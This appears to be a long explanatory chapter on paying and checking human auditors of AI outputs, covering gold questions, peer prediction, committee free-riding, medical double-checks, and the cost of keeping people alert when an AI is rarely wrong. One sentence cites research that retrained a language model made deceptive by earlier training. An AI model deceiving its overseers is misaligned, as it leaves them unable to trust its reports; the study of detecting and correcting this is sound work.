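Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that have a clear right answer and the same format as the rest of the work. They looked for such questions using a reward model, an AI trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and picked the pairs with the most confident predictions. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. They suggest that experts check the selected pairs.

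Clear questions catch auditors who aren't paying attention, but someone can pass them all and still lack the knowledge to judge a difficult answer. To measure its auditors' detection rate on hard material, an organisation needs hard gold questions, and an expert has to settle the right answers first.

Gold questions also become less useful once auditors learn to recognize them. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite work showing that annotators can identify repeated questions by comparing notes, and they recommend using a few dozen to a hundred so that the set is harder to learn. Employers can make more by altering items they have already checked, for example by inserting a known error into a good answer. If one judgment in ten goes to a gold question, a $20,000 audit costs about $2,200 more. Where auditors review AI suggestions, the employer can also attach a wrong suggestion to a gold question, which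 makes it a sentinel task, discussed in a later section.

### When there is no right answer

Gold questions don't suit an audit that asks which of two answers is more helpful, because careful people disagree. A common alternative is to have an expert redo some of the work and count how often the auditor agrees. Liu and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer in each pair, and the expert and the auditor are both typical of the public. A careful auditor then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while one who flips a coin agrees on 50%. An auditor who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees on about 56%, so it would take thousands of checks to tell that auditor from a fully careful one.

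Even an ideal check, based on the exact share of people who preferred each answer, would need 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator on three of the four datasets studied. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an employer who can afford that many expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

Liu and colleagues propose to compare auditors with themselves. The employer shows some of the items twice, well apart, and counts how often the two judgments match. If an auditor takes care on a share η of the items, the expected share of matches is

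½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.1, a careful auditor matches 95% of the time and a coin-flipper still matches 50%. Telling full care from 80% care, with a 5% risk of error either way, now takes just over 100 repeated items, or about $214 at the running example's price. Because each person is the standard for his or her own work, an unusual taste doesn't count against anyone.

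The saving depends on how careless auditors behave. The formula assumes that they guess afresh each time, but an auditor who passes everything, or who always picks the answer on the left, will match their earlier judgments perfectly. Swapping the two answers on the second showing would expose auditors who always pick the left but not those who pass everything, so a pass-or-flag audit still needs some gold questions with outputs known to be bad. Auditors may also match by remembering their earlier judgment or pasting both copies into the same chatbot. The comparison with expert checks rests on assumed values of δ too, so it is a good argument for trying the method but not yet evidence that it works.

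### Pass-or-fail bonuses and sliding ones

The employer also has to decide how an auditor's pay depends on the check results. A pass-or-fail bonus is a fixed sum for scoring above some mark, while a sliding bonus, which economists call a linear contract, is proportional to the score.

Liu and colleagues compare the two in a principal–agent model. The company announces the contract, and the annotator then chooses how much care to take, weighing the pay against the effort. They use as a benchmark an ideal case where the company can observe care directly and pay a fixed wage for the amount it wants. Any real contract leaves the company somewhat worse off than this, and they ask how fast the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, *n*, grows.

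| Bonus | Shortfall shrinks in proportion to | Shortfall after four times as many checks (100 to 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1/√(*n* log *n*) | 44% of what it was |
| Sliding | 1/*n* | 25% of what it was |

They also prove that no contract of any kind can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than 1/*n*.

Extra checks do little to improve a pass-or-fail bonus, and they can make it safer for auditors to ease off. For example, a company might set the pass mark at 70% but want auditors to work at their full 80% accuracy. With 100 gold questions, an auditor who eases off to 76% accuracy raises the risk of missing the bonus from under 1% to about 7%. With 1,000 questions, the same auditor runs practically no risk, because bad luck is very unlikely to lower the score to 70%. To keep auditors working at full accuracy, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 80%, and then some careful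 auditors will miss the bonus through bad luck.

The model assumes that annotators dislike risk and want higher pay to accept it, so the risk of bad luck costs the company money. Under a sliding bonus, luck averages out over the checks, and one more correct answer earns the same amount for an auditor who gets 70% right as for one who gets 80% right.

This result depends on several assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators can choose any level of care on a continuous scale. In an earlier model by Frick and colleagues (2023), which allowed only a fixed list of effort levels, the pass-or-fail bonus approaches the ideal exponentially fast as the number of checks grows, and the sliding bonus approaches it more slowly. If annotators are indifferent to risk, a sliding bonus reaches the ideal with any number of checks. The main analysis also covers only choices between two options, and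 the company has to know enough about how burdensome annotators find effort to predict how they will respond.

The rates apply as the number of checks grows, so they don't show which bonus is better for a batch with two gold questions. For an employer with dozens of checks per person, the sliding bonus looks safer. Under self-consistency checks, it must rise fairly steeply with the match rate, because an auditor who flips a coin will match half the time and collect half the bonus. If care costs $50 per batch and δ is 0.1, the full bonus must exceed about $111, and the employer can lower basic pay to offset this.

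### Paying auditors for agreeing with each other

Because several committee members judge the same output, their answers can also be checked against each other. The simplest scheme would pay auditors whenever they agree, but it would pay them more for skipping the reading. Two honest auditors in the running example agree on 68% of answers, while two who always answer "fine" agree on 100%.

Peer prediction is the name for payment rules that score people against each other in a way that makes honesty pay. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version for work in which people also choose how hard to try. It pays for agreement on the same item, minus the agreement to be expected on unrelated items:

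1. Pick an answer that auditors A and B have both judged. Score 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
2. Look at other answers, some judged by A and different ones judged by B, and work out how often each of them flags.
3. Calculate how often two people with those flag rates would agree by chance, and subtract this from the score.

Suppose half the answers are bad. Two honest auditors who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of the answers and would agree on 50% by chance, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per answer on average. If both always say "fine", they earn nothing, because they agree every time but would also be expected to agree 100% of the time by chance. An auditor who flags answers at random also earns nothing on average, whatever the flag rate and whatever the other auditor does. The employer sets the dollar value of a point high enough that 0.18 points more than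 covers the effort of checking an answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful work is an equilibrium under their payment rule, which means that nobody can gain by changing behaviour while everyone else stays honest and careful. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. The rule needs no answer key and works with only a few judgments per item.

### Objections to peer prediction

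Rare errors shrink the reward. For auditors who are right with probability *p* when a share π of the answers is bad, the average score is

2(2*p* − 1)²π(1 − π)

If 10% of answers are bad, as in the running example, an honest auditor gains an average of 0.065 points per answer by taking care, instead of 0.18. If 1% are bad, the gain is 0.007. To pay the auditor an average of $1 per answer for taking care, the company would have to value a point at about $5.60 when the gain is 0.18, $15 when it is 0.065, and $140 when it is 0.007.

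Pay then depends heavily on luck. The simplest version of the rule uses one other answer from each auditor in step 2. Under that version, an honest auditor's average over 100 answers in the running example would typically be off by about 0.06, almost as much as the true value of 0.065. Roughly one honest auditor in seven would average below zero. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million assessments by students of each other's coursework. They treated the variability of scores as an important test of a rule, partly because it affects fairness.

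*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as the honest one. If everybody reports the opposite of what they believe, they agree just as often and earn the same 0.18. This is hardly a practical worry, because auditors would have to coordinate and would save no effort compared with being honest.

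A shared shortcut is much more dangerous. Suppose the auditors all flag the longer half of the answers without reading any. They agree on every answer and would agree by chance on half, so each earns 0.50, almost three times the reward for honest work. The proof excludes this by assuming that a person who makes no effort can only guess, and that auditors don't know who their peers are. In practice, people can find the same shortcut without speaking to each other.

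Auditors have degrees of suspicion but can only flag or pass, which creates a further problem. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that, for several well-known rules, most of the equilibria found under the simpler assumption then disappear. In the running example, an auditor who thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong should pass it. But because that is twice the usual risk, a colleague is more likely than usual to flag the answer (32% against 26%), and the auditor earns more under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule by flagging it too. The paper also uses this analysis to design a more robust rule.

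### What people did when researchers tested it

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, imagined that they were children on Halloween. All the children in a group visited the same house, and each secretly received one sweet. The house gave out either mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears. A clown then asked each child which sweet they had received and paid them by comparing the children's claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds, and each player saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

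The researchers tried four payment tables based on a rule by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that predates the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Honesty was an equilibrium under all four.

| Pay per round if all make the same claim | Expected pay if all are honest | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | $0.91 | About 46% with everyone claiming M&M's |
| $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% with everyone claiming gummy bears |
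| $0.80 | $0.90 | None with everyone honest |
| $0.15 | $0.50 | None with everyone honest |

In the first two versions, only about one game in twenty ended with everyone honest. The last two made identical claims unprofitable, and players stopped making them but still weren't honest. Another group of players received a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such payment rules, concludes that peer prediction made people less honest.

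That seems fair for this game, but the players already knew which sweet they had received, so telling the truth took no effort. An auditor has to work to find out whether an answer is wrong, and flat pay gives no reason to do that work. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategy. The players also met the same partners round after round, which made coordination easier, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* notes that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium. The experiment shows that people will look for whatever pattern pays, and that a proof that honesty is one equilibrium is weak evidence that they will reach it. Because of the differences between the game and an audit, it doesn't show that the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule would fail in an audit.

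There are few other tests. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related rule, the Bayesian truth serum, set the incentives. That rule asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. According to the 2024 review, a 2020 forecasting experiment is unconvincing, partly because it is unclear whether participants understood the rules.

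Peer prediction is hard to use for pay in practice because people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. An auditor can understand "$1 for every gold question you get right" at once, but the Dasgupta–Ghosh formula takes a page to explain. The same scores could still help an organisation decide whose work to inspect. Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to AI models, which don't need the rules explained to them. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer-prediction scores to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness.

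### Auditors who paste in AI answers

A chatbot is now the easiest shortcut for auditors to share. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI for a summarising task. An organisation that pays $2 for a human judgment and receives a chatbot's has overpaid for something it could have generated itself. It may also wrongly believe that people, rather than another AI, have confirmed an AI judge's verdicts.

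Software that looks for AI-written prose is no help when the whole answer is "flag" or "pass". Zhang, Pang and colleagues instead adapt peer prediction. The employer has an AI label the same items and then looks for agreement between workers that the AI's labels can't explain:

1. Sort the items by the AI's label, so that everything it flagged is in one group and everything it passed is in another.
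2. Within each group, measure how often a worker agrees with colleagues on the same item.
3. Subtract how often the worker's labels match colleagues' labels on different items from the same group.
4. Average the results over the groups, weighted by size.

Suppose half the answers are bad and the AI is right 80% of the time. Two workers who copy the AI's labels would earn 0.50 under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, but here they score zero. Within the group that the AI flagged, they flag everything, so they match on different items as often as on the same one. Two honest auditors who are right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, score about 0.115 because they still tend to agree on which of the AI's labels are wrong.

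To test the method, Zhang, Pang and colleagues took real ratings of social media comments and of AI answers, and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often an original worker scored higher than a cheat when one of each was drawn at random. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

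| Task | Plain agreement | Agreement minus chance | Dawid and Skene's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The AI labels made a large difference only for preferences. For the comments, nearly all of the improvement came from subtracting chance agreement. The new method was also more consistent. In the worst tenth of the trials on preferences, it scored 0.77 or below, while the older method, agreement minus chance, scored 0.43 or below, which means it sometimes ranked cheats above honest workers. The employer doesn't need AI labels for every item, because labels for half of the items were usually enough to beat the older method.

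Real cheats may be harder to catch because they might use a different model from the employer's, or read the item and only sometimes defer to the AI. Using a different model leaves some agreement unexplained, so the researchers suggest trying several models and keeping each worker's lowest score. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but doesn't prove cheating.

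The method may also become less useful as AI improves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that it suits tasks on which people remain the standard. If the AI in the example above were right 95% of the time, honest auditors would score only 0.034, because it would make few mistakes for them to agree about. The models tested, including GPT-4, are now several generations old. For factual audits, it may be more practical to include gold questions that current chatbots get wrong, and to replace them whenever a new model can answer them.

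### Does performance pay make people more careful?

All these schemes rely on people taking more care when they are paid for it, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), a study of bonuses for good work on crowdsourcing platforms, describes earlier findings as somewhat contradictory. One experiment found that the size of the bonus made no difference to quality. In another case, a very small bonus led to worse work than no bonus. The study's own experiments looked at why bonuses improve quality and for which tasks, so bonuses seem to help with some tasks and not others. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate.

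Part of the confusion may come from the comparison group, workers on flat pay. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* found that these workers may behave as if they were on performance pay, because they expect the employer to reject bad work. A bonus then adds little incentive, and the employer may see no effect and wrongly conclude that workers don't respond to money.

The best-known success of performance pay concerns the quantity of work. The economist Edward Lazear studied a company that replaced car windscreens and found that workers' performance rose significantly after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen fitted. Auditors who earn $2 per judgment are already paid this way. The payment rewards them for judging more answers, whether or not they judge carefully, and a careless verdict is harder to notice than a badly fitted windscreen. An audit manager who reads that incentives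 raise output should therefore ask whether the researchers measured the quality of the work or only the number of tasks completed.

A bonus could be worthwhile if it raised auditors' accuracy from 80% to 85%. Three independent auditors who are each right 85% of the time reach a correct majority on 93.9% of answers, nearly as many as five auditors at 80%. The company could therefore pay each of the three up to $1.33 more per judgment before five ordinary auditors became cheaper. If the bonus had no effect, it would waste up to $4 per answer, or $40,000 over the whole audit. To test the bonus for much less, the company could offer it to a random half of its auditors and give both halves the same gold questions. About 900 gold judgments from each half, costing $3,600 in total before bonuses, would detect a rise from 80% to 85% four times out of five.

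## Do committee members leave the work to one another?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that auditors read as carefully in a committee of nine as they would alone. But someone in a large committee has less reason to be careful, because one vote seldom changes the verdict. Under majority rule, an auditor's vote matters only when the others are evenly split. If a committee has 2*m* + 1 members and each is right with probability *p*, the chance of this is

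C(2*m*, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ

If each auditor is independently right 80% of the time, the chance that one member's vote decides the majority verdict is 32% in a committee of three, 15% in a committee of five and under 5% in a committee of nine.

Suppose an auditor's vote is right 50% of the time if they don't read the answer and 80% of the time if they do. Reading then raises the chance of a correct verdict by 30 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the auditor casts the deciding vote. Suppose also that each auditor values a correct verdict at $10 and considers the effort of reading equivalent to losing 50 cents.

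| Auditors | Value of reading if all the others read | Share of answers each auditor reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 3 | $0.96 | 100% | 89.6% |
| 5 | $0.46 | 96% | 93.3% |
| 7 | $0.25 | 72% | 89.5% |
| 9 | $0.14 | 57% | 86.1% |

In a committee of three, reading an answer is worth more to each member than the 50 cents it costs, so everyone reads. In a committee of five, it is worth only 46 cents to a member whose colleagues always read. If the colleagues skip some answers, ties become more common and reading becomes more valuable. Its value reaches 50 cents when each member reads 96% of the answers, so the committee settles at that rate.

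Nine auditors would be right 98.0% of the time if they all read everything. Here they are right 86.1% of the time, which is worse than three auditors at a third of the price. With 25 auditors, reading isn't worth 50 cents even to someone who knows that nobody else has read the answer, because one vote changes the verdict only if the other 24 tie, and 24 guesses tie only 16% of the time. As a result, nobody reads and the committee is right half the time.

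The dollar values are invented, and the result depends on their ratio. If reading took only 10 cents' worth of effort, all nine auditors would read everything. The table also assumes that all members of a committee behave alike.

### Juries that stop listening

Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, found that a larger jury can reach worse verdicts because its members pay less attention. In his model, all jurors want the right verdict, but paying attention takes a fixed amount of effort, and each juror decides whether to do it. He was responding to American judges who had said that six-person juries are inferior to twelve-person ones.

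Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, reworked the model for jurors who are right 75% of the time when they listen and abstain when they don't. The effort of listening offsets a tenth of the benefit they get from a correct verdict. Accuracy then peaks at three jurors. This result depends on Mukhopadhaya's assumption that a jury on which nobody listens never benefits from its verdict. If such a jury tosses a coin instead, jurors lose less by not listening, and accuracy is highest with a single juror.

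Jurors may also divide the work unevenly. Bag and colleagues show that some jurors can ignore the trial completely while the rest behave like a smaller jury, and no juror would gain by changing their own behavior. In the best arrangement of this kind, extra jurors stop improving accuracy but don't reduce it. A company that pays every auditor $2 would still pay for these extra members.

### Why an oversized committee may lose little

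*A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) reaches a more reassuring result. The committee members in its model also share a goal and decide whether to pay a fixed cost for information. But they then pool everything they have learned and make the best decision it supports, instead of just counting votes.

In their earlier draft, Koriyama and Szentes (2007) write the condition for the *k*th member to investigate as

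*g*(*k* − 1) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of investigating and *g*(*k* − 1) is the benefit to that member of one more piece of information when the others have already collected *k* − 1. Each new piece adds less than the last, so everyone investigates up to a certain committee size and not beyond it. The best committee has either that size or one more member.

In a larger committee, some members do nothing or investigate only some of the time. Koriyama and Szentes prove that even the worst such outcome is better than that of a committee with two fewer members than the best size. They conclude that the largest possible committee might be the best choice if an organisation doesn't know how informative its members' investigations will be. They count the members' effort but no fee for sitting on the committee, so their advice fits unpaid committees better than audits.

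The proof also requires the value of extra information to fall quickly. It does for sufficiently precise measurements with normally distributed errors, for example, but not for plain yes-or-no evidence, where a second opinion can at most produce a tie and so adds nothing. In the table above, where this assumption doesn't hold, the best committee has five members, but nine do worse than three. Koriyama and Szentes's result would apply better to auditors who share evidence or report how sure they are.

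### When members choose how much to learn

The members discussed so far either investigate or don't, but an auditor can also investigate partially, for example by checking one citation out of six. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) analyses members who can choose any amount of information and report it on a continuous scale. Each member learns less in a larger committee, but the total amount of information they acquire doesn't fall.

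A member keeps learning until a little more information is worth no more than the effort it takes. The value of that information depends on how much the whole committee knows. If each unit of information takes the same effort, committees of any size learn the same total amount, and doubling the membership halves each person's work. If the effort per unit rises as a person learns more, a larger committee learns more in total, because each member can learn only the units that take the least effort.

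Accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows only if the effort needed to learn a little more starts at zero for a member who knows nothing yet. Otherwise, it levels off below 100%. César Martinelli found in 2006 that committees whose members each learn very little can approach perfect accuracy, but his result required a stricter condition because members received only yes-or-no signals.

These models give different results mainly because they make different assumptions about the fixed cost of getting started. Koriyama and Szentes argue that such a cost is common, since a juror has to sit through the trial even if he ignores it. Auditing probably has one too, because an auditor must open the answer, read the question and find the source before learning anything. That makes it risky to rely on many auditors each doing a little work.

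### Rewarding the whole committee

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020), in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, ask whether payments can stop committee members from leaving the work to one another. They first suppose that everyone affected by a decision shares the cost of the committee's research. In their example with 21 people, a one-person committee is right 85% of the time, a committee of three 73% and a committee of nine 70%. Smaller committees are more accurate in this example because each member is more likely to decide the result. Larger committees can be more accurate if research is expensive overall but the first bit is almost free.

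Costs can be shared only if someone can verify them. If nobody can, Gersbach and colleagues propose a bonus for unanimous votes. When everyone else has found the right answer, a member who slacks off risks breaking the unanimity and losing the bonus. The committee needs at least three members, and three is the cheapest size because further members only duplicate the research. But in one example with five members, the bonus can lead either to everyone learning the truth or to each member being right only about 74% of the time. A larger bonus can rule out the worse outcome.

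In an audit, a unanimity bonus would have the same flaw as paying auditors whenever they agree, because a committee whose members all pass everything unread would always earn it. This cannot happen in the model because it is assumed that both options are equally likely to be right and that members always vote according to what they have found.

### Auditors who don't care about the verdict

All these models assume that members want the committee to be right, but a paid auditor may not care. Auditors who get flat pay, whose work nobody checks and who have no interest in the result won't read the AI outputs even when working alone, so colleagues can't make them less careful. Members can free-ride only if they have a stake in the committee's result, which may come from professional pride or from how they are paid.

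*Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees* (Teshima, 2024) studies members whose only stake is their pay. The employer eventually learns the truth but can reward members only for the committee's decision, not for their own votes. Each member weighs the cost of investigating against the bonus multiplied by how much investigating raises the chance of a correct verdict. The bonus therefore has to rise as a single vote becomes less likely to decide the outcome.

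The table shows the formula's results for auditors who are 80% accurate, when half the answers are bad and reading takes 50 cents' worth of effort. The last column shows the cost of paying each auditor for their own correct judgments instead.

| Auditors | Bonus each needs for a correct verdict | Expected bonuses per answer | Expected bonuses if paid individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
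| 3 | $5.21 | $14.00 | $4.00 |
| 5 | $10.85 | $51.11 | $6.67 |
| 9 | $36.33 | $320.57 | $12.00 |

With nine auditors, the company would pay over $320 in bonuses for $4.50 worth of effort. Individual bonuses are far cheaper because an auditor's score doesn't depend on whether the others are split. A company that knows the right answer can check individual votes as easily as the verdict, so it has little reason to base bonuses on the group's result. Teshima's model suits a board of directors better, since shareholders see what the board decided but not which directors did the preparation.

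Teshima proves that auditors are cheapest to motivate under majority rule and most expensive under unanimity. If three auditors must all object before an answer is flagged, an auditor's vote on a good answer changes the result only when both colleagues have wrongly flagged it, which happens 4% of the time. By Teshima's formula, requiring unanimity would raise expected bonuses from $14 to $64 per answer.

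Teshima finds that the best committee size first rises with the auditors' skill and then falls, because highly skilled auditors rarely disagree. In a committee of three auditors who are each right 95% of the time, each casts the deciding vote less than 10% of the time.

### Experiments with a second checker

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested for it with 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants had to open two sensor readings to verify each one. They also had to order chemicals and change coolant, so every check took time from other work. Some worked alone. Others were told that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's performance would count.

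People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 84.6, or 25% fewer. Each pair covered an average of 125.0 diagnoses, counting those that at least one partner fully checked, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Pairs would have covered about 137 if each partner had checked as often as a lone worker and the two had skipped diagnoses independently. The gap between lone and partnered workers grew over time, as lone workers checked slightly more and partnered ones slightly less.

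The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the second person. The automation also never failed, so the researchers measured checking rather than errors caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who expected only their team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as those working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person.

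A drop of that size would be very damaging in a committee that decides by majority. If it lowered each auditor's detection rate from 80% to 60%, even a committee of nine would catch fewer errors than one auditor working alone at 80%. This is only an illustration, because the experiments tested pairs and counted an error as caught if either person found it. The organisation can address the problem without changing the voting rule by telling auditors that it will score their individual judgments, and then doing so.

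Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. If each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three is still safer than one person, but adding more people eventually makes the crew less safe.

### Second readers who help

In breast screening, a second checker can be worth having. The standard in Europe is for two people to read each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements, while one reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the Dutch data described earlier, the second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by 13%.

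Other studies also found that two readers detect more cancers than one. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that, among 28,636 women, two readers detected 148 cancers and one reader detected 137. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with discussion of disagreements raised the detection rate from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers, so much of the benefit may have come from who the second reader was.

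The Dutch study doesn't rule out loafing among radiologists. It compares the first reader's results with the pair's, but the first reader knew that someone else would look. If that knowledge made first readers less careful, a radiologist working alone would have found more cancers, and the real benefit of the second reader would be smaller. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* acknowledges this problem. Still, the radiologists had reasons to stay careful that the people in the plant simulation lacked. A supervisor discussed all their recall decisions every six weeks, and a missed cancer matters more than a missed fault in a simulation.

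A second reader who can see the first one's decision may also copy it. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed data on 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no problem, the second recalled almost the same share of women either way, 2.32% with the decision visible and 2.33% with it hidden.

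That is mildly encouraging, because if seeing an "all clear" made readers relax, they would have recalled fewer women when they could see it. But the centres that hid decisions may have differed in other ways. Even first readers at those centres recalled fewer women, although hiding decisions could not have affected them. The comparison also doesn't measure loafing that comes simply from knowing that a colleague reads the same images, since all the readers knew that.

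### Second checks that exist on paper

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites research in which hospital nurses did the required double-check of medications more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes medication checks that two nurses had to sign as "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and some thought a repeat check was pointless when the patient and the dose were familiar. One explained that the dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

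Independent second checks may still reduce errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not established how independent the checks were. Two signatures on an AI audit likewise don't show that two people read the source, because software can easily hide the first verdict from the second auditor but can't make that auditor open the source.

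An organisation can measure free-riding among its own auditors. It could randomly assign some outputs to one auditor and others to a committee of five, tell the auditors truthfully which is which, and mix the same gold questions into both. With about 80 judgments of bad outputs in each group, spread across many auditors, it would notice a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% about four times out of five. Larger committees remain an option if the two rates are similar, but if committee members have a much lower rate, the organisation should start scoring auditors individually before it pays for more of them.

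## What happens when the AI is almost always right?

An auditor can rely on the AI, as well as on colleagues, instead of checking the AI's suggestions. If the AI is right 99% of the time, someone who approves everything unread is also right 99% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy gives that person very little reason to start reading. Keeping people checking the AI therefore costs more as it becomes more reliable, a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, named the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025.

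### What attention costs

The model by Yin and colleagues from the first section, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *e* is the auditor's effort, makes it possible to calculate that cost. In its simplest version, *e* lies between 0 and 1, the auditor corrects an AI error with probability *e*, and the effort costs the auditor *e*²/2. An auditor who earns a reward *R* for each correct output then makes, on average,

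*R* × [1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises the auditor's expected pay at the rate *Rp* and their cost at the rate *e*, so the auditor stops at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, at which the auditor corrects half of the AI's errors, the company has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Average pay for approving everything unread | Pay per AI error corrected |
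|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 999,500 |

The auditors' effort is worth only 0.125 per output in every row. Nearly all of the money goes to auditors for outputs that the AI got right without them.

The company could avoid this by charging auditors 49.50 per output and then paying them 50 for each correct one. Yin and colleagues rule that out by assuming payments can't fall below zero. This assumption is realistic, since few people would take a job in which they might owe their employer money.

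According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational organisation might delay adopting a better AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The formula shows why this would help. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of outputs, but all of its mistakes fall in a tenth that everyone can recognise, such as questions about recent events. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough there. Nobody needs to check the rest, and the average cost per output falls from 49.75 to about 0.48.

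### Would a cleverer bonus help?

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond a fixed reward per correct output. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* as the AI improves. Under any other rule based only on accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, which also has no upper limit. The result covers pass-or-fail bonuses, ordinary gold questions and payments for agreeing with colleagues.

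The proof starts from the small range of accuracy that auditors can affect. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the laziest auditor is 99% accurate and the best is 100% accurate. Pay has to rise steeply within that last percentage point to make effort worthwhile, and the required slope is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. If the pay scale maintains the required slope throughout, pay grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

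When the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 1%, 1/*p* rises tenfold but its logarithm only doubles. The logarithmic figure is a minimum, though, and Yin and colleagues don't show that any practical scheme gets close to it.

The result also applies only to a single pay rule that must work at every error rate. A company that knows its AI is wrong 1% of the time can design a bonus for that rate. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, an auditor who reads nothing leaves about 100 errors, and one who corrects half of them leaves about 50. If auditors choose one effort level for the whole batch, a bonus of about 2,500 for leaving no more than 60 errors would lead them to choose an effort of 0.5. The average cost would be 0.23 per output instead of 49.75.

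But the company could count the remaining errors only if it already knew the right answer for all 10,000 outputs, and then it wouldn't need the auditor. An affordable check of 100 outputs would contain one AI error on average, and none 37% of the time. In practice, it is hard to tell a careful auditor from a careless one because a check rarely includes an output on which they would differ.

### Sentinel tasks

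Yin and colleagues propose to create such outputs on purpose. In a sentinel task, the company shows the auditor an AI suggestion that it knows is wrong. Each output becomes a sentinel with probability *ρ*, and the auditor earns a bonus *b* for each sentinel corrected. Auditors know *ρ* and *b* but not which outputs are sentinels. Their expected gain from effort is

*ρbe* − *e*²/2

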